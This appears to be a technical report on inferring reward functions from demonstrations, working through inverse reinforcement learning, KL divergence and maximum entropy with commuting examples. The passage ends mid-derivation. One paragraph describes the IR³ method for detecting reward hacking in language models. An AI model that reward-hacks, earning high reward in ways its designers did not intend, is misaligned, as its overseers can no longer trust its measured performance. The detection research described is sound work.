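# Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrations by Minimising the Divergence between Data and a Trajectory Model

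## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The answer is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, higher where things go better for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a program searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward function from the behaviour.

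One family of methods uses each candidate reward to predict behaviour. For example, if a driver cared only about time, we could predict which routes they would take and how often. Each candidate gives a probability distribution over entire trajectories, and the method selects the candidate whose distribution diverges least from the observed behaviour. Economists were already estimating preferences from sequences of choices in the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and machine learning researchers have arrived at nearly the same equations.

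### A commute as a decision process

Suppose a driver goes from home to work each morning. The back streets always take 30 minutes. The motorway is 5 minutes away, and four days in five it is clear and the driver needs another 15 minutes. One day in five there is a jam, and the driver can either sit in it for 45 minutes or leave at the next exit and arrive in 30.

The standard mathematical description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the driver can be in (at home, on a clear motorway, in a jam, at work), and its actions are the choices available in each. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state once the driver has acted. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the Markov decision process as a simplification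 of a harder setting in which the agent sees only part of the state. The simpler setting fits this example because the driver can see the jam.

For now, the reward is −1 per minute. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward r arriving t steps from now counts as γᵗr. We can set γ = 1 for a short commute, but in a task with no end, a γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite.

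A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Say this driver takes the motorway nine mornings in ten and, in a jam, leaves at the exit half the time. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions from the start of an episode to its end, such as home, motorway, jam, exit, work. Its probability is a product, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write in this form:

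p(τ) = I(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here I is the probability of the starting state, π the policy and P the transition dynamics. The morning with the jam and the exit has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09. Only the 0.9 and the 0.5 give evidence about what the driver wants, because the 0.2 depends on the traffic.

Solving the problem forwards means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Leaving the jam is faster than staying in it, so the motorway takes 5 + 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 23 minutes on average, compared with 30 on the back streets. The optimal driver always takes the motorway and always leaves a jam.

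### Too many rewards fit

An observer doesn't know what reward the driver is maximising and wants to infer it from the map, the traffic odds and demonstrations (recorded trajectories, or parts of them). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Andrew Ng and Russell presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also warned of what they called degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same observed policy optimal.

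The worst case takes two lines. Let the reward be zero everywhere. Then every policy π earns

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 0 ] = 0,

so no policy beats any other and all of them are optimal. The driver's habits fit this reward perfectly, and so would circling a roundabout until noon. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the point to any constant reward, and notes that rescaling a reward leaves behaviour as it was. (The constant has to apply over episodes of equal length, or endless ones. A constant −1 per step would favour short trips.)

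More data does not help. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, put it, the reward stays unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The algebra shows why. Take rewards that depend on the state alone, and number the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state is a₁. Jordan Alexander sets out Ng and Russell's condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*: the choice a₁ is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

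(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I is now the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from that state onwards. The condition holds when a₁ leads, on average, to next states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. R = 0 satisfies it, and so does any positive multiple of a solution or sum of two solutions, so the observer can narrow the reward down only to a cone of possibilities.

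Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. They preferred rewards that put the widest gap between the best action and the next best, and among those they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Both rules are sensible, but they reflect the analyst's taste, and nothing in the driver's behaviour supports either. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper, still introduces the problem as ill-posed and gives the all-zero reward as its example.

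Even after degenerate solutions are excluded, more than one reward can fit the demonstrations. For example, a driver who never crosses a toll bridge may mind the toll a little or detest it. Both possibilities fit every recorded trip, and the driver's behaviour would reveal the difference only if the other roads closed. Gleave and Toyer note that many rival rewards differ only in states that the demonstrations never reach. Which rewards an observer can tell apart depends on the model of the demonstrator and on the environments in which the observer sees the demonstrator act.

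### Why not copy the driver?

Behavioural cloning avoids the difficulty of inferring a reward by learning a policy directly. It uses supervised learning on the recorded pairs of state and action to fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. It needs no model of the traffic and no planning, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call it attractive for its simplicity and wide applicability. They say its main weakness is that small errors accumulate. A slightly wrong turn puts the learner on a street that the demonstrations seldom or never cover, where its next prediction is worse and takes it further from the demonstrated routes.

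A second weakness of a learned policy is that it can fail when the environment changes. If the motorway closes, the policy "at home, take the motorway" gives no usable action. A reward of −1 per minute still ranks every remaining route, so a planner can use it to find a new one. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the transition dynamics can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

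Economists estimate preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data contain almost no information about what a lower tax would do, so a model that only summarised past purchases could not predict its effects. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

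People can also read a reward if it is small. If it is a weighted sum of minutes, tolls and hills, anyone can look at the weights and object to them. This gets harder as the reward grows. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted route preferences for Google Maps from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, but its reward has 360 million parameters, too many for anyone to read one by one.

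The remaining alternative is to write the reward by hand, which is harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi consider a car merging onto a busy motorway. Rewarding the car for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out its distance from the cars in front and behind, and each fix requires more tuning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Pieter Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, also used driving as its standard example, because people can drive but can hardly say how they trade one consideration against another.

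This also drew in alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. One of them recalls the reasoning in *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. In the early to mid 2010s, a very naive version of the plan was to collect a vast record of human behaviour, infer from it a reward that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise that reward. People saw many problems with this even then. By 2022, the common practice was a related but cruder method, which fits a reward to people's stated preferences and trains a neural network using that reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) includes inverse reinforcement learning among the ways to learn a reward, but points out that, besides the ambiguity, demonstrating what you want can be impractical, since asking for coffee at 8 every morning is much easier than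 making it yourself for several days to show that you want it.

### A demonstrator who is usually right

Early methods assumed a perfectly rational demonstrator, an assumption that fails if the demonstrator makes even occasional mistakes. The commuter above takes the back streets one morning in ten, but a perfect optimiser would do so only if the two routes were exactly equal in value. One careless morning would therefore rule out every reward that makes the motorway the better route.

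The usual repair is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, demonstrator, for whom better trajectories are exponentially more likely:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)/σ)

R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and σ sets the amount of noise. Leave jams aside, and suppose that the motorway takes 20 minutes and the back streets 22. With σ = 1 the odds are e² to 1, about 7.4 to 1, so this driver takes the motorway 88 per cent of the time. With σ = 2 the figure falls to 73 per cent. As σ shrinks to zero the driver becomes a perfect optimiser, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Only the gap of two minutes matters: routes of 120 and 122 minutes would give the same odds. Doubling both the reward and σ changes nothing either, so an observer cannot separate the two and may as well fold σ into the reward. (Where chance plays a part in what happens next, the formula needs more care, since a driver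 can choose the motorway but cannot choose a clear one.)

Gleave and Toyer interpret the noise in the driver's choices as random mistakes. Economists derive the same formula for single choices by assuming that the driver makes no mistakes but has reasons the observer cannot see, such as a parcel to drop off or a dislike of the morning sun. We cannot tell from the data which interpretation is right, but the difference matters to anyone acting on the driver's behalf, who would want to correct a mistake and respect a reason. Neither interpretation covers errors that people make in a predictable direction, and a Boltzmann model will tend to represent a consistent bias as a preference.

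The noise rules out the all-zero reward. Under that reward a Boltzmann driver takes both routes equally often, so a record of 90 mornings out of 100 on the motorway would be very unlikely. But Rawat and Rust observe that one can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Exponentiating this reward gives back those probabilities exactly, so it fits perfectly. Such a reward only restates the demonstrator's policy and will transfer no better than a cloned one. Any hope of transfer rests on assumptions the analyst makes beforehand, for instance that the reward depends only on minutes and tolls.

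### Entropy and KL divergence

Comparing the behaviour predicted from a candidate reward with the demonstrations requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Most of these methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to entropy.

The entropy of a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), where the sum is over all outcomes x. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is. If a driver chooses between two routes by coin toss, the entropy of the choice is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the driver takes the motorway nine times in ten, it is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325, and if the driver always takes the same route, it is zero.

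The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

Draw outcomes from p, ask each time how many times more probable p made that outcome than q did, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Let the data be 90 per cent motorway and 10 per cent back streets, and let the model be the even split that a reward of zero predicts. Then

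KL(data ‖ model) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368
KL(model ‖ data) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

The order of the two distributions therefore matters. The first quantity is the forward KL and the second is the reverse KL. They can differ much more than they do here. If the driver never took the back streets, the forward KL would be ln 2, while the reverse KL would be infinite, because the model would give half its probability to a route that does not appear in the data.

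This example is enough to infer a reward. If d is the reward of the motorway minus that of the back streets, with σ absorbed into it, the model's probability for the motorway is e^d/(e^d + 1). This equals the observed 0.9, making the divergence zero, when d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the driver cared only about time, and each minute saved were worth one unit of reward, d would be 2.0 and the predicted share would be 88 per cent, which a hundred mornings are too few to distinguish from 90 per cent.

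The denominator e^d + 1, called the normalising constant, is a sum with one term for each route. A trip through twenty junctions with two ways onward at each has more than a million routes, and the sum changes whenever the candidate reward does. Most of the technical work in the field deals with the difficulty of handling this sum.

To infer a reward, one first writes down the trajectory model, which is the distribution over trajectories that a candidate reward implies, and its divergence from the demonstrations. Comparing this model with the principle of maximum entropy shows what the model assumes. One then has to deal with the normalising constant, either by computing it exactly in small problems, estimating it from samples, or avoiding it by training a classifier. Next, one chooses which divergence to minimise and whether to learn a policy along with the reward. Real demonstrations have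 gaps, so the model must also allow for unrecorded information. Finally, one checks whether the inferred reward matches the demonstrator's.

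## Writing down the trajectory model and the divergence

The trajectory model gives each trajectory a probability of the form

p_θ(τ) = q(τ) · exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z(θ)

where θ stands for the numbers that describe a candidate reward, such as the price a driver puts on a minute or a toll. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form and define each factor. The reference distribution q(τ) says how likely the trajectory is before reward comes into it. In their version it contains only the environment's contribution:

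q(τ) = I(s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The term q(τ) is the product that gave a trajectory's probability in the previous section, without the policy's factors. The trajectory model replaces those factors with the exponential of the total discounted reward R_θ(τ), as in the Boltzmann model, with the noise σ absorbed into the reward. Dividing by the normalising constant Z(θ), which is the sum of q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) over all trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to one.

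The commute has only four trajectories. Suppose each minute costs 0.1 units of reward.

| Trajectory | Minutes | q(τ) | exp(R) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back streets | 30 | 1 | 0.0498 | 0.0498 | 0.301 |
| Motorway, clear | 20 | 0.8 | 0.1353 | 0.1083 | 0.654 |
| Motorway, jam, exit | 35 | 0.2 | 0.0302 | 0.0060 | 0.037 |
| Motorway, jam, stay | 50 | 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.0013 | 0.008 |

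The products add up to Z = 0.1654, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. The values of q add up to 2.2 rather than 1 because q leaves out the probabilities of the driver's own choices. Their sum doesn't affect the last column, since doubling every q would also double Z.

In the last column, the model gives the driver about a 6 per cent chance of hitting a jam on the motorway, although the true figure is 20 per cent. The exponential gives more probability to trajectories with a high reward, even when that reward is due to luck, so the model in effect treats the driver as able to influence the traffic. The problem disappears when actions have deterministic outcomes, as in the rest of this section's examples. Maximum causal entropy, covered in the next section, corrects it in the general case.

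### Which parts are latent

If a recording contains every state and action, an observer can compute q(τ) and R_θ(τ) under any candidate θ. Many recordings are incomplete. For example, a phone that logs its position every five minutes may miss the moment when the driver left the motorway, and it does not record whether the driver meant to stop at a school on the way. The missing turn and the intended stop are latent variables, which are in the model but not in the data. To score such a recording, the observer has to sum the probabilities of all the full trajectories consistent with it, or use a bound on that sum, derived in a later section.

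Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) takes the point of view of an agent that has yet to act. The agent's future actions are latent variables that become known as it takes them, whereas the hidden state of the world and the parameters of its own model never become known. Someone studying a finished recording can usually observe the actions, so they are data rather than latent variables.

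The reward parameters θ are also unknown, but they take one value for the whole data set, and the methods in this section look for a single best value. Hafner and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to treating θ as a latent variable and putting all belief on one value. Z(θ) is not a separate unknown, because θ and q determine it.

### From divergence to likelihood

Let p_data be the distribution of the demonstrations, so that a route the driver took in six trips out of ten has probability 0.6. The forward KL splits into two sums:

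KL(data ‖ p_θ) = Σ p_data(τ) ln p_data(τ) − Σ p_data(τ) ln p_θ(τ)

The sum on the left is minus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on θ. The sum on the right is the average log-likelihood, meaning the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the model. The θ that minimises the divergence therefore also maximises the likelihood.

This holds for any model with adjustable parameters. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (2021) states it for the broad class of distributions proportional to exp(−energy), to which the trajectory model belongs if one reads energy as negative reward. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes through the same steps for inverse reinforcement learning, with the dynamics written out factor by factor. Inserting the trajectory model gives

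ℓ(θ) = E_data[ln q(τ)] + E_data[R_θ(τ)] − ln Z(θ)

where E_data is the average over the demonstrations. The term with q does not depend on θ, so the objective comes down to the average reward of the demonstrations minus ln Z(θ).

When trajectories are continuous, such as the path of a robot arm, a finite set of recordings is a set of isolated points, and its divergence from any smooth model is infinite. The likelihood is still finite, though, and the recordings are usually treated as samples from a smooth distribution. The aim is then to reduce the divergence between that distribution and the model.

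### The gradient

To improve θ step by step, a program needs the gradient of ℓ, which gives the direction in which ℓ rises fastest. The only difficult part is ln Z(θ). Differentiating a logarithm puts Z underneath, and differentiating each exponential brings down the gradient of its reward:

∇ ln Z(θ) = (1/Z(θ)) Σ q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) ∇R_θ(τ) = Σ p_θ(τ) ∇R_θ(τ)

The factors q, exp(R) and 1/Z have recombined into the model's own probabilities, so the gradient of ln Z is an average over trajectories drawn from the model. The gradient of the objective is then

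∇ℓ(θ) = E_data[∇R_θ(τ)] − E_model[∇R_θ(τ)]

*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the gradient by the same route, starting from the KL divergence.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and tolls, then ∇R is the list of features. The gradient compares the minutes and tolls in the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If the demonstrator pays fewer tolls than the model predicts, the next step lowers the weight on tolls. The formula does not require a weighted sum. It works equally well for a neural network, and *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it with rewards based on distances.

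*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) describes each training step as lowering the energy of configurations near the data and raising it elsewhere. LeCun (2006) adds that the upward pull on each possible answer's energy is proportional to the probability the model currently gives that answer. Training therefore quickly reduces the probability of a trajectory that the model wrongly rates as likely, but has little effect on one whose probability is already very low.

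Weighted sums also make ℓ easier to maximise. The second derivative of ln Z is the variance of the features under the model, which is never negative, so ℓ is concave and any local maximum is a global one. Snoswell and colleagues can therefore use a standard optimiser. With a neural network reward, ℓ is not guaranteed to be concave, and an optimiser may stop at a θ that is only a local maximum.

### Three routes, worked in full

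Suppose a driver can choose between three routes of length 1, 2 and 3, and over ten mornings takes them 6, 3 and 1 times. Nothing is left to chance, so q = 1 for each route. The candidate reward is −θ × length, and a positive θ means that the driver dislikes distance. Then

Z(θ) = e^(−θ) + e^(−2θ) + e^(−3θ)

The average length of the demonstrations is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3)/10 = 1.5. Leaving out the term for q, which is zero, the objective is

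ℓ(θ) = −1.5θ − ln Z(θ)

At θ = 0, the modelled driver is indifferent between the routes, so each has a probability of one third and the average length under the model is 2. Since R = −θ × length, its derivative with respect to θ is −length, and the gradient is −1.5 − (−2) = +0.5. The observed driver takes shorter routes on average than an indifferent driver would, so θ should rise.

| θ | Probabilities of routes 1, 2, 3 | Model's average length | Gradient | ln Z(θ) | ℓ(θ) |
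|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | 2.575 | +1.075 | 3.408 | −1.908 |
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.000 | +0.500 | 1.099 | −1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.680 | +0.180 | 0.180 | −0.930 |
| 0.834 | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 1.500 | 0 | −0.350 | −0.901 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.425 | −0.075 | −0.592 | −0.908 |

The gradient is zero when the model's average length equals the observed 1.5. With x = e^(−θ), that condition simplifies to 3x² + x − 1 = 0, whose positive root is x ≈ 0.434, so θ ≈ 0.834.

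The fit is close but not perfect. In the model, each extra unit of length multiplies a route's probability by 0.434. In the data the corresponding ratios are 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/3 ≈ 0.33, and no single θ can produce both. The remaining divergence is about 0.003 nats (the unit of entropy and KL with natural logarithms). A reward with a second parameter, such as a separate penalty for the longest route, would fit exactly, but ten mornings are too little data to justify adding one. Even the estimate of θ is imprecise, since the curvature of ℓ at its peak implies a standard error of about 0.46.

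The answer also depends on the choice of q. Suppose the observer already knew that drivers in this town split 60, 30 and 10 per cent across the three routes, and used those figures as the reference distribution. Then θ = 0 would reproduce the data exactly, and the inferred reward would be zero. The driver may dislike distance as much as before, but the reference already accounts for that, so the reward describes only how this driver departs from the reference. Snoswell and colleagues identify the choice of q as the difference between two established methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning takes q from the dynamics alone, whereas relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning also multiplies in a baseline policy's probabilities.

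*IR³* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind to detect reward hacking in language models, where a model earns high reward in ways its designers did not intend. It treats a response to a prompt as the trajectory and an existing language model as the reference distribution, so the reward describes how the model under study differs from the existing model. Each prompt x has its own constant Z(x). Adding any amount f(x) to the reward of every response to that prompt multiplies Z(x) by e^f(x) and leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore show which of two responses to the same prompt has the higher reward, but not whether one prompt is better to receive than another.

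### Fitting behaviour to a reward, and a reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning can also minimise a divergence that involves the trajectory model, and there Z causes no trouble. Hafner and colleagues give a framework that covers both problems. The agent minimises KL(actual ‖ target), where the actual distribution describes what happens and the target distribution describes what the agent prefers to happen. In a conceptual paper without experiments, they argue that many known objectives, from ordinary reward-seeking to several kinds of exploration, follow from this formula with different choices of target and latent variables.

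In reinforcement learning, the actual distribution contains the trajectories that the agent's policy produces, and the target is the trajectory model for a given reward. Expanding the divergence gives

KL(policy ‖ p_θ) = E_policy[ln(p_policy(τ)/q(τ))] − E_policy[R_θ(τ)] + ln Z(θ)

The dynamics appear in both p_policy and q, so they cancel, and the term with the ratio is minus the entropy of the agent's choices. ln Z(θ) is constant because the agent's policy does not affect θ. The agent therefore does best by collecting reward while keeping its choices varied.

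In the three-route example with θ fixed at 0.834, a driver who always takes the shortest route has a divergence of 0.484 from the target, one who chooses each route equally often has 0.220, and one who follows the model's probabilities has zero. Leaving out ln Z = −0.350 raises each score by 0.350, to 0.834, 0.570 and 0.350, so the order and the best policy stay the same. Hafner and colleagues therefore allow a target that does not sum to one.

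The constant still has a meaning. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) proves that ln Z is the highest attainable value of expected reward minus the divergence from the reference distribution. With q = 1 for every route, that amounts to reward plus entropy, and the best driver's expected reward of −1.251 plus an entropy of 0.901 is indeed −0.350. (When chance plays a part, a real agent may fall short of this value, because it cannot choose its luck.)

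An agent that maximises expected reward alone, without the entropy, would always take the shortest route. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) show the difference in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, using a simulation in which the target distribution had two humps, centred on 1 and 4. Maximising the average log-probability of outcomes under the target produced a single sharp spike, while minimising the divergence reproduced both humps almost exactly. They connect this to people's habit of spreading their choices in repeated gambles. When one option pays off 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, people often choose the worse one in about a tenth of trials, whereas a reward maximiser never would. They suggest that this variety may help in a changing world, so a demonstrator's apparent noise may have causes other than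 mistakes and hidden motives.

Reward inference uses the same formula but adjusts the other argument. The actual distribution is now the record of what the demonstrator did, and it stays as it is. The observer changes the target by changing θ. Up to terms without θ,

KL(data ‖ p_θ) = −E_data[R_θ(τ)] + ln Z(θ) + constant

and ln Z(θ) now changes with every step. Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, set the two objectives next to each other for a method that alternates between them. The loss for the reward contains ln Z, and the loss for the policy omits it.

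Hafner and colleagues also discuss targets with adjustable parameters, but their examples avoid the difficulty. In an image model, for instance, the target consists of a probability for each hidden code and a probability for each image given its code. Both distributions add up to one for every setting of the parameters, so there is no constant to compute, whereas an exponentiated reward is not guaranteed to add up to one.

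Hafner and colleagues call KL(actual ‖ target) the reverse KL because, in their main use, the distribution being adjusted comes first, as it does in variational inference, the standard method for approximating a complicated distribution by a simpler one. This report names the divergence according to where the data appear. Reward inference puts the data first, so what they call the reverse KL is the forward KL in this case.

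### Why Z cannot be dropped

If someone fitting the three routes leaves out ln Z, as one can in reinforcement learning, the objective becomes −1.5θ. Its gradient is −1.5 everywhere, so every step lowers θ and the process never stops. The model gives the longest route a probability of 0.665 at θ = −1 and more than 0.99 at θ = −5, although the driver took that route on only one morning in ten. At θ = −5, the shortened objective has risen to 7.5, while the true average log-likelihood has fallen to about −7.5.

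Even if θ must be positive or zero, −1.5θ is largest at θ = 0, which describes a driver who does not care about distance. Every trip has some length, so maximising the reward of the demonstrations alone will always favour a weaker dislike of distance. The full objective also includes ln Z, which falls when the routes the driver avoided have lower reward, and a fall in ln Z improves the objective. Raising θ from 0 to 0.834 lowers the reward of the demonstrations by 1.251, but it lowers ln Z by 1.449, from 1.099 to −0.350, so the objective improves overall.

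Maximum likelihood also cannot estimate the constant as a free parameter alongside θ. As Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) explain in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, if ln Z can take any value, making it more and more negative raises the likelihood without limit, and the "probabilities" then add up to far more than one. Their own method does estimate the constant as a free parameter, but it replaces the likelihood with a classifier's objective, discussed in a later section.

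The constant cancels in one useful case. Under a single reward, the ratio of the probabilities of two trajectories τ and τ′ is

p_θ(τ)/p_θ(τ′) = q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) / [q(τ′) exp(R_θ(τ′))]

and does not contain Z. A planner can therefore compare two routes without knowing the constant. An observer comparing two rewards θ and θ′ on the same trajectory needs the ratio Z(θ)/Z(θ′), which does not cancel. *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) notes that this prevents the direct use of standard Bayesian methods, because they repeatedly evaluate the likelihood, or ratios of constants, at different parameter values.

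*rePIRL* (2026), which infers rewards for the steps of a language model's reasoning, notes that the traditional calculation of Z would have to go through all possible states and actions. If a model chooses each word or word fragment from 50,000 possibilities, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts just 100 choices long. The gradient does not contain the value of Z, and *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) describes training image models with it without ever computing Z. However, the gradient does require an average over trajectories drawn from the current model, and when a demonstrator acts over many steps, working out what the current model would do is itself a planning problem.

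## How the method compares with maximum entropy

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting the trajectory model ends once the model's average features equal those of the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) starts from that equality, requiring the modelled driver to match the demonstrator's average features, such as minutes and tolls per trip. This relies on Abbeel and Ng's (2004) guarantee that if the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, matching the averages gives the same expected reward as the demonstrator's, whatever the weights are.

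Many distributions meet this requirement. In the three-route example, the demonstrations had an average length of 1.5, and so do all of these:

| Probabilities of routes 1, 2, 3 | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750, 0, 0.250 | 1.5 | 0.562 |
| 0.500, 0.500, 0 | 1.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 (the data) | 1.5 | 0.898 |
| 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 1.5 | 0.901 |

Ziebart and colleagues choose among the distributions that satisfy the constraints by using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy. This is the least committed choice because it favours no trajectory more than the averages require. For example, the 50–50 split rules out route 3, even though an average length of 1.5 gives no reason to do so.

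Gleave and Toyer mention a justification based on a game. An observer announces a probability for each route and loses −ln p, where p is the probability announced for the route the driver takes. An opponent picks the driver, who can be anyone whose routes have an average length of 1.5. If the observer announces the last row of the table, the expected loss is 0.901 against every such driver. Any other announcement has a higher worst-case expected loss, and the 50–50 split risks an infinite loss because the driver may take route 3.

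### Deriving the exponential form

Write φ(τ) for the features of a trajectory and φ̄ for their average over the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ)φ(τ) = φ̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1.

Lagrange multipliers turn this into a problem without constraints by putting a price on violating each one. With prices θ for the features and λ for the total probability, the function to maximise is

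L(p, θ, λ) = −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ) + θ·(Σ p(τ)φ(τ) − φ̄) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−ln p(τ) − 1 + θ·φ(τ) + λ = 0, so p(τ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) · exp(λ − 1).

Because the probabilities add up to one, exp(λ − 1) must equal 1/Z(θ). The solution is therefore the trajectory model with q = 1 and reward θ·φ(τ). The derivation does not assume a Boltzmann demonstrator. The exponential comes from maximising the entropy, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature constraints. In the example, allowing a slightly longer average route would raise the maximum entropy by 0.834 per unit of extra length, which equals the penalty per unit of distance that maximum likelihood found.

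To see why the two methods agree, substitute the solution back into L. What remains is a function of θ alone:

g(θ) = ln Z(θ) − θ·φ̄ = −ℓ(θ)

For any distribution with the right averages, the constraint terms in L vanish, so L equals the distribution's entropy. Since g(θ) is the maximum of L over all distributions that add up to one, it is at least that entropy. Every θ therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy, and minimising g finds the tightest bound. The values of ℓ computed earlier for the three routes give bounds of 1.908, 1.099, 0.930, 0.901 and 0.908, and the lowest equals the maximum entropy. Minimising g is the dual of the maximum entropy problem. It is also the same as maximising ℓ, so maximum entropy and forward-KL fitting have the same solution when the reward is linear in the features.

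The derivation doesn't determine which features to include. If drivers care about tolls and the analyst leaves tolls out, the distribution still has the highest entropy of any that matches the demonstrations on the remaining features, but the guarantee about expected reward no longer holds.

### A test on taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The model described each route with 22 features, based on its turns and its miles of each road type, speed and width. On 7,403 withheld trips, the most likely route under the model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route taken. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent. Maximum margin planning, which looks for weights that make each demonstrated route score better than its rivals by a clear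 margin, gave 75.3 per cent.

The closest competing model treated each turn as a separate choice, with a probability that depended on the cost of the best route onwards. Its most likely routes scored 77.3 per cent, and the cheapest routes under its learned costs scored 77.7 per cent. The gap was wider in the probability given to the actual route, which was about 2.9 times as high under the maximum entropy model, as a geometric average. Part of that advantage may arise because Ziebart and colleagues simplified the fitting by using a set of reasonably good routes instead of all routes.

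An example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first turn, shows the difference between the two models. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives the separate path 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, and these probabilities change for the return trip. This is known as label bias. The maximum entropy model assigns probabilities to whole paths, so each path gets one third.

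### Chance and the reference distribution

A road network is close to deterministic, since a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. Ziebart and colleagues needed a further step for actions with random results. For example, a player might choose between a safe payment of 1 and a bet that pays 2 or 0 with equal chance.

If someone tosses all the coins in advance, the world is deterministic for any given set of outcomes o. The exponential form then applies with its own constant Z(o), and one can average over the possible sets of outcomes. If the bet would win, Z(o) = e² + e ≈ 10.1 and the player bets with probability 0.731. If it would lose, Z(o) = 1 + e ≈ 3.7 and the probability is 0.269. The player bets half the time overall but wins 73 per cent of the bets, as if they partly knew how the coin would land.

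This average is usually impractical to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour and that Z(o) is the same for every o, which gives the trajectory model with the dynamics in q. The assumption is poor for the gamble, where the two constants differ by a factor of 2.7.

Snoswell and colleagues reach the same formula without it. They replace maximum entropy with the problem of minimising KL(p ‖ q) under the same constraints, where q contains the dynamics. The derivative condition becomes

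ln p(τ) − ln q(τ) + 1 − θ·φ(τ) − λ = 0,

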